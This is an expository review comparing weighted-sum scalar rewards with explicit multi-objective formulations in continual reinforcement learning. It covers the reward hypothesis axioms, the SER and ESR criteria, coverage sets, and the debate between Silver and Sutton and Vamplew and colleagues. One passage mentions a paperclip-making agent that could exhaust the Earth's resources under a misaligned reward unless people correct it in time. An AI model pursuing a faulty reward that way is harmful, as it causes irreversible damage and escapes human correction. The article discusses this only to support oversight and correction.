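# Balancing several objectives in continual reinforcement learning: one weighted sum or an explicit multi-objective formulation

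## Rewards, weighted sums and agents that keep learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score higher. Most practical agents have several objectives. A warehouse robot should deliver quickly, keep its distance from people and spare its battery, and more of one usually means less of another. Engineers mostly combine the objectives into one score, a weighted sum with a fixed weight on each. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the scores separate and trade them off by a rule that someone can choose or change afterwards. Choosing between the two approaches is harder when the agent never stops learning, because the weights must then suit it for as long as it runs, or somebody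 has to change them while it is running.

### The loop, the reward and the return

The standard account of reinforcement learning is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, and time into steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the warehouse robot's position and charge, and who is standing in the aisle) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Learning means changing the policy based on experience.

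What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of its rewards over time. Some tasks come in episodes, like games of chess, and after each one the environment resets to a starting position. There the return can be a plain sum. A robot with a long working life has no final step, and a plain sum could grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less:

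G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 instead of infinity.

Discounting is already a trade-off between present and future rewards, and it can make a large but distant penalty negligible. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) considers an action that brings an immediate benefit B and makes a penalty C unavoidable d steps later. If the safe alternative earns nothing, a discounting agent takes the action whenever B is greater than γᵈC. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, a penalty of 10,000 is discounted to about 0.43, so a benefit of 1 outweighs it. Some researchers instead maximise the average reward per step, which counts early and late rewards equally, but a single finite harm can then have no effect on the average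 over an endless run. Even when an agent has only one objective, someone still has to decide how to combine its rewards and penalties over time.

### Several objectives at once

In an example from the textbook chapter, a robot arm that picks up and places objects receives +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. This reward combines two aims, and the size of the penalty sets the trade-off between them. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the same approach on a larger scale, with a reservoir that feeds a power plant. The engineer might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output and a smaller penalty for each time step in which farmers go short of water. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the numbers and trains it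 again until the behaviour is acceptable.

The multi-objective version changes one part of the loop: the reward becomes a vector, a list with one number for each objective. An objective, in this sense, is one thing that the agent should achieve or preserve, with its own reward signal. Each policy then has a value vector, the list of returns that it earns on average, one per objective. (The average is there because chance plays a part, and the same policy can have good and bad runs.)

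For example, a warehouse robot might have three working modes, each with a daily score for deliveries and another for safety margin. Higher is better on both.

| Mode | Deliveries | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

One mode dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. No mode in the table dominates another. Fast beats balanced on deliveries, 10 to 4, but loses on safety, 0 to 4. Careful beats balanced on safety and loses on deliveries by the same scores, and fast and careful each beat the other by ten points on one objective. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. If the choice is only between these three modes as they stand, all three are Pareto-optimal and the front consists of (10, 0), (0,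 10) and (4, 4).

With an ordinary reward, any two policies compare: one earns more, or they tie. With value vectors that breaks down, and the table alone cannot settle which mode the robot should use. For that one needs to know what the owner prefers. A utility function supplies the answer in the form of a rule that turns a list of returns into one score. The simplest such rule is the weighted sum, which the technical literature also calls linear scalarization:

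u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Each objective has a weight w, which sets how much one unit of that objective adds to the score. Hayes and colleagues assume that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

Many reasonable preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum. The owner might care only about the worse of the two scores, or might want safety to reach some minimum before deliveries count at all. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a commuter in a self-driving car who wants comfort to be high before the car gains any speed. Researchers generally require a utility function to be monotonic, meaning that improving one objective without worsening the others never lowers the score. When nobody knows the utility function in advance, one can prepare a coverage set, a collection of policies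 that includes a best one for every utility function in some class. Another option is to treat an objective as a limit the agent must respect, rather than trading it off against the others.

### Good on average, or good every day

One can average the returns over many runs and then apply a utility function u, or apply u to the returns from each run and then average the scores. If G is the list of returns from one run and E is the average over runs, the first method gives u(E[G]), called scalarized expected returns (SER), and the second gives E[u(G)], called expected scalarized returns (ESR). The two names are easy to mix up.

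Deschamps and colleagues illustrate the gap with a car whose user wants a minimum level of both speed and comfort. The car maximises speed for the first half of the year and comfort for the second. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, the user needs at least 0.4 on each, and the car's daily scores for speed and comfort are (0.9, 0.1) until July and (0.1, 0.9) after that. The yearly average is (0.5, 0.5), which meets both thresholds, so the utility of the average is high even though the car misses one of the thresholds every day.

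*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an earlier example of the same kind. One policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives, and another averages only 1 on each. But the first policy's utility is zero on every individual run, so anyone who depends on the outcome of individual runs should choose the second.

The right measure depends on who bears the outcome and how often. Hayes and colleagues again use the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones, and the utility of the average is the right measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be judged separately. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and cares about its average power use and delay, with a patient who undergoes a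 treatment once and isn't helped by a good average across other people.

With a weighted sum, both measures pick the same policy, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can pick different policies only when the utility function is nonlinear, for example when it has a threshold.

Mertens and colleagues add a third option, applying the utility function at each time step, before any summing. The harm from a car hitting an obstacle, for example, grows faster than the force of the impact, so many light knocks do not add up to one heavy crash. To test whether the placement changes behaviour, they built a small scheduling problem in which three employees of unequal skill share three tasks of unequal toxicity for 30 days. Each employee's dose is a separate objective. The utility function drops steeply around a daily dose of 25 or, in its monthly version, around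 a total of 400.

The agent that maximised average utility per month rotated the staff, and everyone's dose stayed near the monthly threshold. The agent that maximised the utility of the average rotated the two more skilled employees and sacrificed the least experienced one. When the utility function was applied at the daily level, the agent mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skill. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only three random seeds and each criterion had its own learning algorithm, which may explain some of the difference. Mertens and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept, and it already follows from the algebra that the criteria can favour different policies.

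Judging every run by itself assumes separate runs, which an agent with one long life does not have. Deschamps and colleagues study agents whose utility function changes over time. They choose average utility because, they argue, a good episode under one set of preferences should not compensate for a bad one under another. Their agents still work in episodes, though. Without episodes, somebody has to choose the period over which the outcome should be acceptable, such as an hour, a shift or a month. The warehouse robot's scores are per day, so a day is the natural period for it, but another choice could favour a different policy.

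### Learning without an end

Developers usually train a learning system, freeze it and then put it to use. By contrast, in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a problem as continual reinforcement learning "if the best agents never stop learning".

The formal definition starts with a set of fixed behaviours, which Abel and colleagues call a basis. The basis might contain every policy that a particular neural network can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. One can then describe a learning agent as switching between members of this set as it gains experience. A problem is continual if every best agent keeps switching forever, meaning that no possible course of events would make it settle on one member for good.

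Abel and colleagues' example is a grid world with ten variants, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step the world has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching variant, without any signal to the agent. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action. One version kept correcting its estimates by the same fraction, while the other made smaller and smaller corrections until it effectively stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning collected more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

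Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis, so the same problem can stop being continual if the set of fixed behaviours changes. For example, the warehouse manager might alter the weights every week and send the robot the new ones. If the basis holds only policies that ignore the weights, none of them stays best and the robot has to keep switching. But if it holds policies that take the weights as an input, one of them might be best throughout, and the robot could in principle stop learning. Whether changing aims require endless learning therefore depends on what the robot knows about the change and on what its policy can represent. Hayes and colleagues make a related distinction between a change in how the environment works and a change in what the user wants from an unchanged environment.

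Another difference between a continual agent and one that trains once and freezes is that nobody resets the continual agent's environment. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (2026) notes that deployed agents can rarely reset or revisit states, or rely on the environment's rules staying the same. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared learning with and without occasional random resets and found that, overall, the policies learned with resets were significantly better. In one task, where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the agent without resets stayed near the same configuration for a long time. It failed to find a way out that did exist, and a reset would have freed it.

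When the environment is never reset, the effects of an agent's actions last. An exhausted resource stays exhausted, and a robot that damages a shelf has to work around the damage afterwards. Conditions also drift, which exposes the agent to two opposite failures. One is catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new destroys earlier abilities, and the other is loss of plasticity, where the agent gradually becomes unable to learn at all. The aims may also change. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a commuter in a self-driving car who hears of an emergency and suddenly cares much less about comfort, leaving the car no time for a long period of relearning.

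Researchers disagree about how much of the standard toolkit still applies to continual learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, list four foundations of the field that they consider at odds with continual learning, including the expected sum of rewards. Abel and colleagues are more conservative. They leave open how to combine rewards into a measure of performance, but assume that one reward function captures all of the agent's goals, in line with the reward hypothesis. Their definition therefore offers no independent evidence that a single reward is enough.

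Meinert and colleagues, most of them at the London company FractalBrain, set a more demanding target than Abel's. They list ten properties, or desiderata, that a lifelong agent should have. The first lays down the conditions: no outside signals about which task is current or when it changes, no resets, and learning during use. The others ask the agent to

- keep useful old abilities while staying able to learn,
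- live within finite memory and computing power,
- organise its computation in reusable levels,
- control what its sensors take in,
- remember over a lifetime, and credit early actions for late effects,
- pick up skills before any reward makes them useful,
- predict the consequences of its actions, and revise those predictions,
- make trade-offs between outcomes,
- coordinate several plans that overlap in time.

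The entry on trade-offs covers conflicts between now and later, between competing objectives, and between frequent small gains and a rare disaster that an average would hide. The agent should also revise how it settles these conflicts as conditions and priorities change.

They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties in a single continuing lifetime, and they found none that covers all three trade-offs, with revision, under those conditions. They call their list opinionated and their review selective, and they are proposing their own benchmark, so a reader may want to discount the exact number ten. They also allow that an agent might learn continually without meeting every item. Still, the gap looks real, although parts of such an evaluation exist. They describe an experiment by Anand and Precup in which an agent learned through one uninterrupted run while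 its rewards reversed on an unannounced schedule. But the continual multi-objective benchmark in their review still resets the environment and signals each change of objectives. Much of the evidence comparing weighted sums with separate objectives comes from agents given similar help, so applying it to a robot that must learn in a single lifetime takes some extrapolation.

### One number, one sum, fixed weights

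Arguments about weighted sums tend to conflate three claims, each stronger than the last: that the reward is a single number, that this number is a weighted sum of the objectives, and that the weights never change. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and many objections to fixed weights do not apply to the first.

A reward can be a single number without being a weighted sum. For example, the warehouse robot's reward could be the lower of its two scores at the end of each day, a rule that no choice of weights reproduces. As Mertens and colleagues point out, applying a nonlinear utility function at each step and adding up the results gives an ordinary single-reward problem. Applying the function to the total over a whole run is harder to handle, because the value of one more delivery then depends on how many came before. Hayes and colleagues note that this invalidates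 the equation that many standard algorithms use to split a return into the reward so far and the reward to come.

The weights in a weighted sum can also change over time. If the objectives are quantities of goods that a company buys and sells, the natural weights are market prices, which fluctuate. A weighted sum is exactly right on any given day, and it remains so the next week with the new prices as weights.

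An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, so changing behaviour is weak evidence of changing weights. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, as an example of evolving preferences, a robot that should move fast when energy is abundant and carefully when it is short. But a fixed reward can also make the best action depend on energy. In the textbook chapter, a robot earns 1 for each drink can it collects and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The best action can still be to search on a full battery and recharge on a low one, because the charge is part of the state. A designer could also make the weights depend on the charge, and a single fixed rule would still combine the objectives into one number. The harder case is a change that the designer did not foresee and the robot's state does not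 record, such as the owner later deciding that safety matters twice as much.

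## The view that one scalar reward is enough

Defenders of a single reward usually defend only the first of these claims, that the reward can be one number, or scalar. The best-known version is the reward hypothesis. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004 and credits it to Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook. Sutton proposed that one can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single signal the agent receives. On this view, safety, speed and battery life all belong in the reward, and the designer has to combine them properly into one number.

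### One reward, many abilities

A second hypothesis has a similar name but is about where intelligence comes from. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that abilities such as perception, memory and language arise because they help an agent to maximise its reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for reducing its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places.

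Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, although nobody gave it weights for them. So some apparent objectives are means to an end, and an agent can learn how much each one matters in each situation. The warehouse robot's battery may be like this. The robot can't make deliveries with a flat battery, so if it counts deliveries over a long enough period, it has a reason to recharge without a separate reward. Keeping a distance from people is different, because a near miss doesn't reduce the number of deliveries.

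Go also has one undisputed aim, unlike a warehouse. Silver and colleagues argue that intelligence could emerge from almost any reward in a rich enough world, even +1 for each round pebble collected. But an agent that became intelligent by collecting pebbles would have no particular reason to be careful around people. Even if the reward-is-enough hypothesis is right about intelligence, the designer still has to find a reward that strikes the right balance.

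On competing objectives, Silver and colleagues are brief. They write that one number can stand for "weighted combinations of objectives", and that it can also capture a taste for risk or an aversion to it, and the balance between sooner and later. They list multi-objective learning among the specialised problems that researchers study in place of the general one, and argue that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases, while the reverse usually fails. (Critics reply that a single reward is just a list with one entry, which would make the multi-objective problem the general one.)

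### What a single reward assumes

Sutton's wording is too loose to prove or refute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made it precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. Since chance plays a part, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They then show that a reward can reproduce a ranking exactly when the ranking obeys five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk.

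One example is a self-driving taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its owner can combine all three into one reward only if they accept every axiom.

Completeness requires the owner to compare every pair of options, such as a safer trip and a quicker one, and either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Pareto dominance alone does not satisfy completeness, because it does not rank two options when each is better on at least one objective.

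Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which rules out cycles. One natural rule for comparing options on several objectives violates transitivity. Suppose the owner prefers whichever of two routes is better on most of the three objectives. From best to worst, the routes rank A, B, C on safety; B, C, A on timeliness; and C, A, B on energy. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two objectives to one.

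Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change the owner's preference between them. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Suppose the warehouse robot's owner judges each mode by the lower of its average scores for deliveries and safety margin. Fast mode scores (10, 0) and careful mode scores (0, 10), so both get 0 and tie. If a coin toss each morning chooses between careful and fast mode, the averages are (5, 5) and the result is 5. Mixing fast mode with itself still gives 0, so the tie is broken, which violates independence. An owner who takes the lower score each day and then averages gets 0 for both mixtures, which satisfies independence. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can also violate independence.

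Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the axiom also restricts attitudes to risk. An owner who values each extra delivery a little less than the last is risk-averse and still satisfies the axiom, so a scalar reward can represent that attitude. But many people would pay more to cut the chance of a crash from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%. This preference for certainty can violate the axiom, so a scalar reward may be unable to represent it.

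If an owner prefers an on-time arrival to a late one, and a late one to a crash, continuity requires some chance of a crash at which the owner is indifferent between certain lateness and a gamble that ends in either a crash or an on-time arrival. This rules out giving safety absolute priority and sets the exchange rate between crashes and lateness. If an on-time arrival scores 0, a late one scores −1, and the break-even chance is one in a million, a crash must score −1,000,000. People who dislike this calculation may still accept a small risk of a crash by taking a taxi to the airport, which suggests that the axiom is closer to ordinary behaviour than it sounds.

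The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is the new one, and it concerns time. In terms of utility, it amounts to

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). The added step can therefore weaken or remove the owner's preference between the two futures, but it cannot reverse that preference. A utility of this form cannot represent an owner who wants a balanced day, with a careful afternoon after a fast morning and a fast afternoon after a careful morning.

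The designer can get around that restriction by adding a running tally of the day so far to the state and making the reward depend on the tally. Even without the fifth axiom, the first four guarantee a reward that equals, at each step, the change in the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that this can require remembering everything that has happened. A lifelong agent cannot store all of that, so its designer must know in advance which tallies matter.

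A ranking obeys all five axioms if and only if some reward and discount of this form reproduce it. The revised paper includes a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The remaining question is whether to accept the axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis. They say that using the extra expressive power of vector rewards means violating at least one axiom. An owner who insists that one number can't capture the taxi's goals should therefore be able to say which axiom is wrong.

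They also give an algorithm for building the reward. It sorts the possible steps by preference, searches for the odds at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as each step, and calculates the rewards from those odds. To find the discount, it compares taking a step once with taking it twice. The running time grows slightly faster than the number of possible combinations of observation and action. For a taxi with cameras that number is enormous, so in practice an engineer would have to guess at a formula for the reward and adjust it. The theorem doesn't require that formula to be a weighted sum of safety, timeliness and energy.

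Policies are also harder to compare when runs never end. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. If two policies keep overtaking each other forever, the rule cannot rank them, even though the owner can compare any two finite histories. Bowling and colleagues call this rule one simple way to handle infinite sequences and mention others.

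### Having to choose

Another argument for a scalar reward is practical and needs no axioms. When the taxi reaches an amber light, it either brakes or drives on. If driving on saves half a minute and adds a little risk, that choice ranks the time saved above the added risk. If the designers don't name an exchange rate between time and risk, the taxi still acts on one that nobody has checked.

Inconsistent rates are also wasteful. Suppose the taxi gives up two minutes on one road to remove one unit of risk, but does not give up one minute on another road for the same reduction. If it sped up on the first road and slowed down on the second, the total risk would stay the same and the trip would be a minute shorter. Applying one rate everywhere avoids this loss.

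This argument is hard to escape entirely, but it shows only that an agent applies some exchange rate between objectives when it chooses an action. The agent could still learn separate estimates for safety, timeliness and energy, and combine them only at that point. The argument therefore leaves open whether to add up the objectives before or after learning.

The main attraction of adding the objectives into a single reward beforehand is that the existing mathematics applies without modification. The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recount that every such process has at least one optimal policy that never randomises and never changes over time, and that dynamic programming can find one by working out the value of each state from the values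 of the states that can follow it.

These guarantees help a lifelong agent less because they concern a fixed problem with a solution. The same three authors want the field to stop treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. Two smaller benefits still apply to a lifelong agent. Engineers can run standard algorithms unchanged, and they can use a single number to judge whether the agent is improving.

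### A reward that changes with its user

None of these arguments requires fixed weights. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as exam results, costs or carbon dioxide levels. They concede that pursuing a single such signal does not appear to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer, and they propose letting the reward adapt.

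Silver and Sutton sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. During learning, the user gives feedback, such as a level of satisfaction, which fine-tunes the network so that it selects and combines signals better and can correct a faulty reward. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below. They add in a footnote that the feedback can be viewed as a single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing another reward for itself.

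The scalar view can handle a warehouse owner who decides one day that safety matters twice as much. The agent's top-level goal is still to satisfy the owner, whose dissatisfaction enters as feedback and shifts the lower-level reward towards safety. The agent can therefore keep the same top-level reward throughout its life while the weights on its objectives change.

Silver and Sutton report no experiment with this scheme, and they say that other approaches may be possible. They expect that people could often correct a misaligned reward step by step, for example by changing a paperclip-making agent's reward before the agent uses up the Earth's resources, but they add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They warn that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. Correction by trial and error suits mistakes that someone notices and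 can undo, but in an environment that nobody can reset, some mistakes will be neither noticed nor reversible.

Sutton's more recent work keeps the single reward and adds many smaller goals subordinate to it. He has proposed a design for a continually learning agent called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", and The Decoder lists the reward hypothesis among OaK's three core principles. The abstract of a talk on the design, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), describes an agent whose components all learn continually. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes how an OaK agent would invent sub-problems for itself in pursuit of reward, much as a baby works out what it can do with each toy. A defender of scalar reward can therefore let an agent track and pursue many things at once, provided that a single number ultimately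 ranks them.

There is no large-scale demonstration yet. Sutton told the MIT audience that he could not show one mainly because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which the field does not have. He has since left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is also pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning, Fortune (2026) reports. These ventures reflect both researchers' confidence in learning from reward, but they are not yet evidence that one reward can balance competing objectives over an agent's lifetime.

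### Goals that resist comparison

The most direct philosophical objection is to completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Everyday experiences can raise the same problem, and they ask what single scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A reward function has to put both on one scale, so anyone who writes one down has ruled out goals that contain real incomparability, perhaps without noticing. Abel, who also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, does not want to abandon rewards. The three authors say that the hypothesis hardly deserves the name "dogma", and ask researchers to know its limits and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

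Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the warehouse owner can't say whether fast or careful mode is better. If the owner were indifferent, one extra delivery a day in fast mode would be enough to make it the better choice. If the owner still can't say which is better after that improvement, they were not indifferent, and a reward function that gives the two modes equal scores is an inaccurate model of their preferences.

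A defender of scalar reward can reply that the robot still has to run in some mode. The reward should respect whatever preferences the owner has. Where the owner has none, the designer can assign any consistent numbers, and the robot will never pick an option that the owner considers worse than another available one. Chang's work gives this reply some support, since she holds that things may become comparable given a particular use or context, and a warehouse robot has a fairly definite use.

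This is a good reply for a single decision, but it is weaker over a long life because the reward doesn't distinguish the arbitrary exchange rate that filled the gap from the rates the owner meant. The robot will follow the arbitrary rate as strictly as the others, even in situations nobody had in mind when choosing it, and can't tell from the reward where it would have been better to ask. Silver and Sutton's feedback could supply the missing judgement later, if the owner sees what the robot is doing and objects in time.

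## The view that objectives should be kept separate

When a designer adds deliveries and safety into one reward, the robot receives only the total. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent with several objectives should instead receive a reward for each one, learn about all of them, and apply a separate rule to trade them off. They were replying to Silver and colleagues, and they agree that a single reward could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate others and develop a simple language. Nine of the twelve authors also co-wrote the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues, so agreement between the two works is not independent support.

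### Which problem is the special case

Vamplew and colleagues argue, against Silver and colleagues, that scalar reward is a special case of multi-objective reward. A method that works for any number of objectives also works for one, but a method built for one may not work for several.

Once someone fixes a utility function u, the score u(V) is a single number, so a defender of scalar reward could reasonably call the whole arrangement single-objective learning with a complicated objective. But this reduction is impossible until someone knows u. The dispute about generality therefore depends on whether the owner knows u when learning starts and whether u will stay the same.

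If the weights change, an agent that has stored only weighted totals can't recalculate them. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a warehouse robot has tried two routes. One scored 6 for deliveries and 2 for safety, and the other scored 2 and 6. Both total 4, so the robot rates them equally. If the owner then changes the weights to 0.2 for deliveries and 0.8 for safety, the routes are worth 2.8 and 5.2. The robot can calculate these new totals if it stored the separate scores, but if it stored only the old totals, it has to try both routes again.

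Vamplew and colleagues expect keeping objectives separate to matter most in lifelong learning. An agent can act on its current priorities while it learns what its experience would be worth under others, so it can adapt rapidly or even immediately when they change. The benefit comes from experience the agent already has. If the robot had no reason to try the slow, careful routes under the old weights, it can't learn what those routes are like from separate records.

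### People who have to set the weights

A self-driving car has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Vamplew and colleagues don't think anyone can be expected to get the trade-off right on the first attempt. The engineers who write the reward are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. The people who are responsible need to see the available trade-offs before they can choose one.

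Hayes and colleagues call tuning a single reward by hand a semi-blind process, because the designer sees only the policies produced by the rewards they tried. The designer stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best. Weights also make outcomes hard to control, since outcomes need not change in proportion to them. With the warehouse robot's three modes, raising the weight on deliveries from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from careful to fast mode, but raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing, because fast mode still has the highest weighted sum.

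As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of the same control problem, a wet clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one examined the policies produced by several utility functions with various settings, and some were better than any in the earlier study. This is a single comparison, and a more thorough search through scalar rewards might have found the same policies. But it illustrates the complaint that a designer who stops at acceptable results doesn't know whether better policies were available.

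### The argument from biology

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have separate rewards, as one would expect if separate rewards are so useful. Evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but animals pursue food, water, company and sex, and may not internally represent reproduction as a goal. Even the value of eating salt depends on several signals, from taste receptors, from ingestion and from sensors that track the concentration of the blood. They also argue that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

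Advocates of separate objectives argue that dopamine, the obvious candidate for a single reward signal, is unlikely to represent an animal's total reward. Dopamine tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, so a fully expected reward releases none. They see it as a teaching signal that serves many objectives.

Separate drives may still feed into a common currency, a single scale of value. When an animal is both hungry and thirsty, something has to determine whether it walks towards the food or the water. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in valuing options, might represent such a currency. But they argue that the relative value of food and water keeps changing with how hungry and thirsty the animal is.

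A defender of scalar reward can answer that hunger is part of the animal's state, just as battery charge is part of the can-collecting robot's state. Changing exchange rates between objectives are therefore an argument against fixed weights, but a scalar reward that depends on the state can still represent them.

Evolution is also an awkward example for Vamplew and colleagues, because a process with one objective produced creatures with many. They accept that an artificial agent might likewise build its own internal rewards while maximising a scalar one. They object on practical grounds that the agent would have to modify its own structure to do so, whereas a designer who already knows the objectives can simply supply them. The biological example shows that an agent with separate drives can work well, but not that an agent needs them.

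### Four situations that call for separate objectives

Even advocates of multi-objective learning agree that an ordinary algorithm is enough when the utility function is a weighted sum with known, fixed weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* lists cases where it is not enough, and Hayes and colleagues extend the list. Most of these cases fall into four situations.

Sometimes nobody knows the weights while the agent is learning. The survey's example is a public transport system that should reduce both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and the operator has to buy pollution credits, so both objectives can be converted to money. But the price of credits changes daily, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for every possible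 price, and look up the right one each morning.

The weights may also change during the agent's life. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build and each new government has its own priorities. A planner could adapt one policy after every change, but would make poor decisions until the policy had adapted. A set of policies prepared in advance avoids that period, although cancelling half-finished orders after a switch still costs money.

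In other cases a person wants to choose from the options without stating weights. Suppose a new train line would make the transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. According to the survey, pricing the view by the fall in nearby house prices would force people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is often much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. It is harder still for a committee whose members want different things. Hayes and colleagues add an interactive version, in which the agent asks the user to rank possible solutions during learning.

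Finally, the owner may know exactly what they want, but the rule for combining the objectives is nonlinear. The agent then needs only one policy, but standard algorithms may not find it, and adding the run's history to the state can make the problem too large to solve. Of the four cases, this is the only one where separate objectives help even though nothing is uncertain or changing.

### Coverage sets

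An agent that has to be ready for several utility functions needs a coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the owner might have. The agent can leave out any policy that is not the best for at least one of these functions. Where several policies tie for best on a function, the agent needs only one of them for that function.

The size of the set depends on the class. If the owner certainly uses a weighted sum, the agent needs a convex coverage set. For every list of weights w, this set contains a policy π with

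w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every other policy π′,

where w · V is the weighted sum of the value vector. If the agent knows only that more of each objective is better, it needs a Pareto coverage set. For every possible policy, that set contains one that dominates it or has the same value vector.

The warehouse robot's three modes show the difference between the convex and Pareto coverage sets. Fast mode scores 10 on deliveries and 0 on safety, careful mode scores 0 and 10, and balanced mode scores 4 on both. With weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on safety, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so balanced mode is never the best choice under a weighted sum. The convex coverage set therefore contains only fast and careful modes, while the Pareto coverage set contains all three. An owner who judges each mode by its worse score wants balanced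 mode, but a robot prepared only for weighted sums won't have it.

There is an exception when the robot may choose between policies at random and the owner cares about the utility of the average return. Mixtures of policies from the convex set are then enough to build a Pareto coverage set, so the smaller set is sufficient for nonlinear utility functions too. But randomness isn't always acceptable, and Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines. They therefore advise designers to start from what they know about the user, and criticise treating the whole Pareto front as the goal by default.

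### Pareto Q-learning

The simplest way to build a coverage set is to run an ordinary algorithm once for each of many different weights. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, call this inefficient and impractical when every point in a dense grid of weights needs a separate deep-learning run. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced Pareto Q-learning, which learns many compromises at once.

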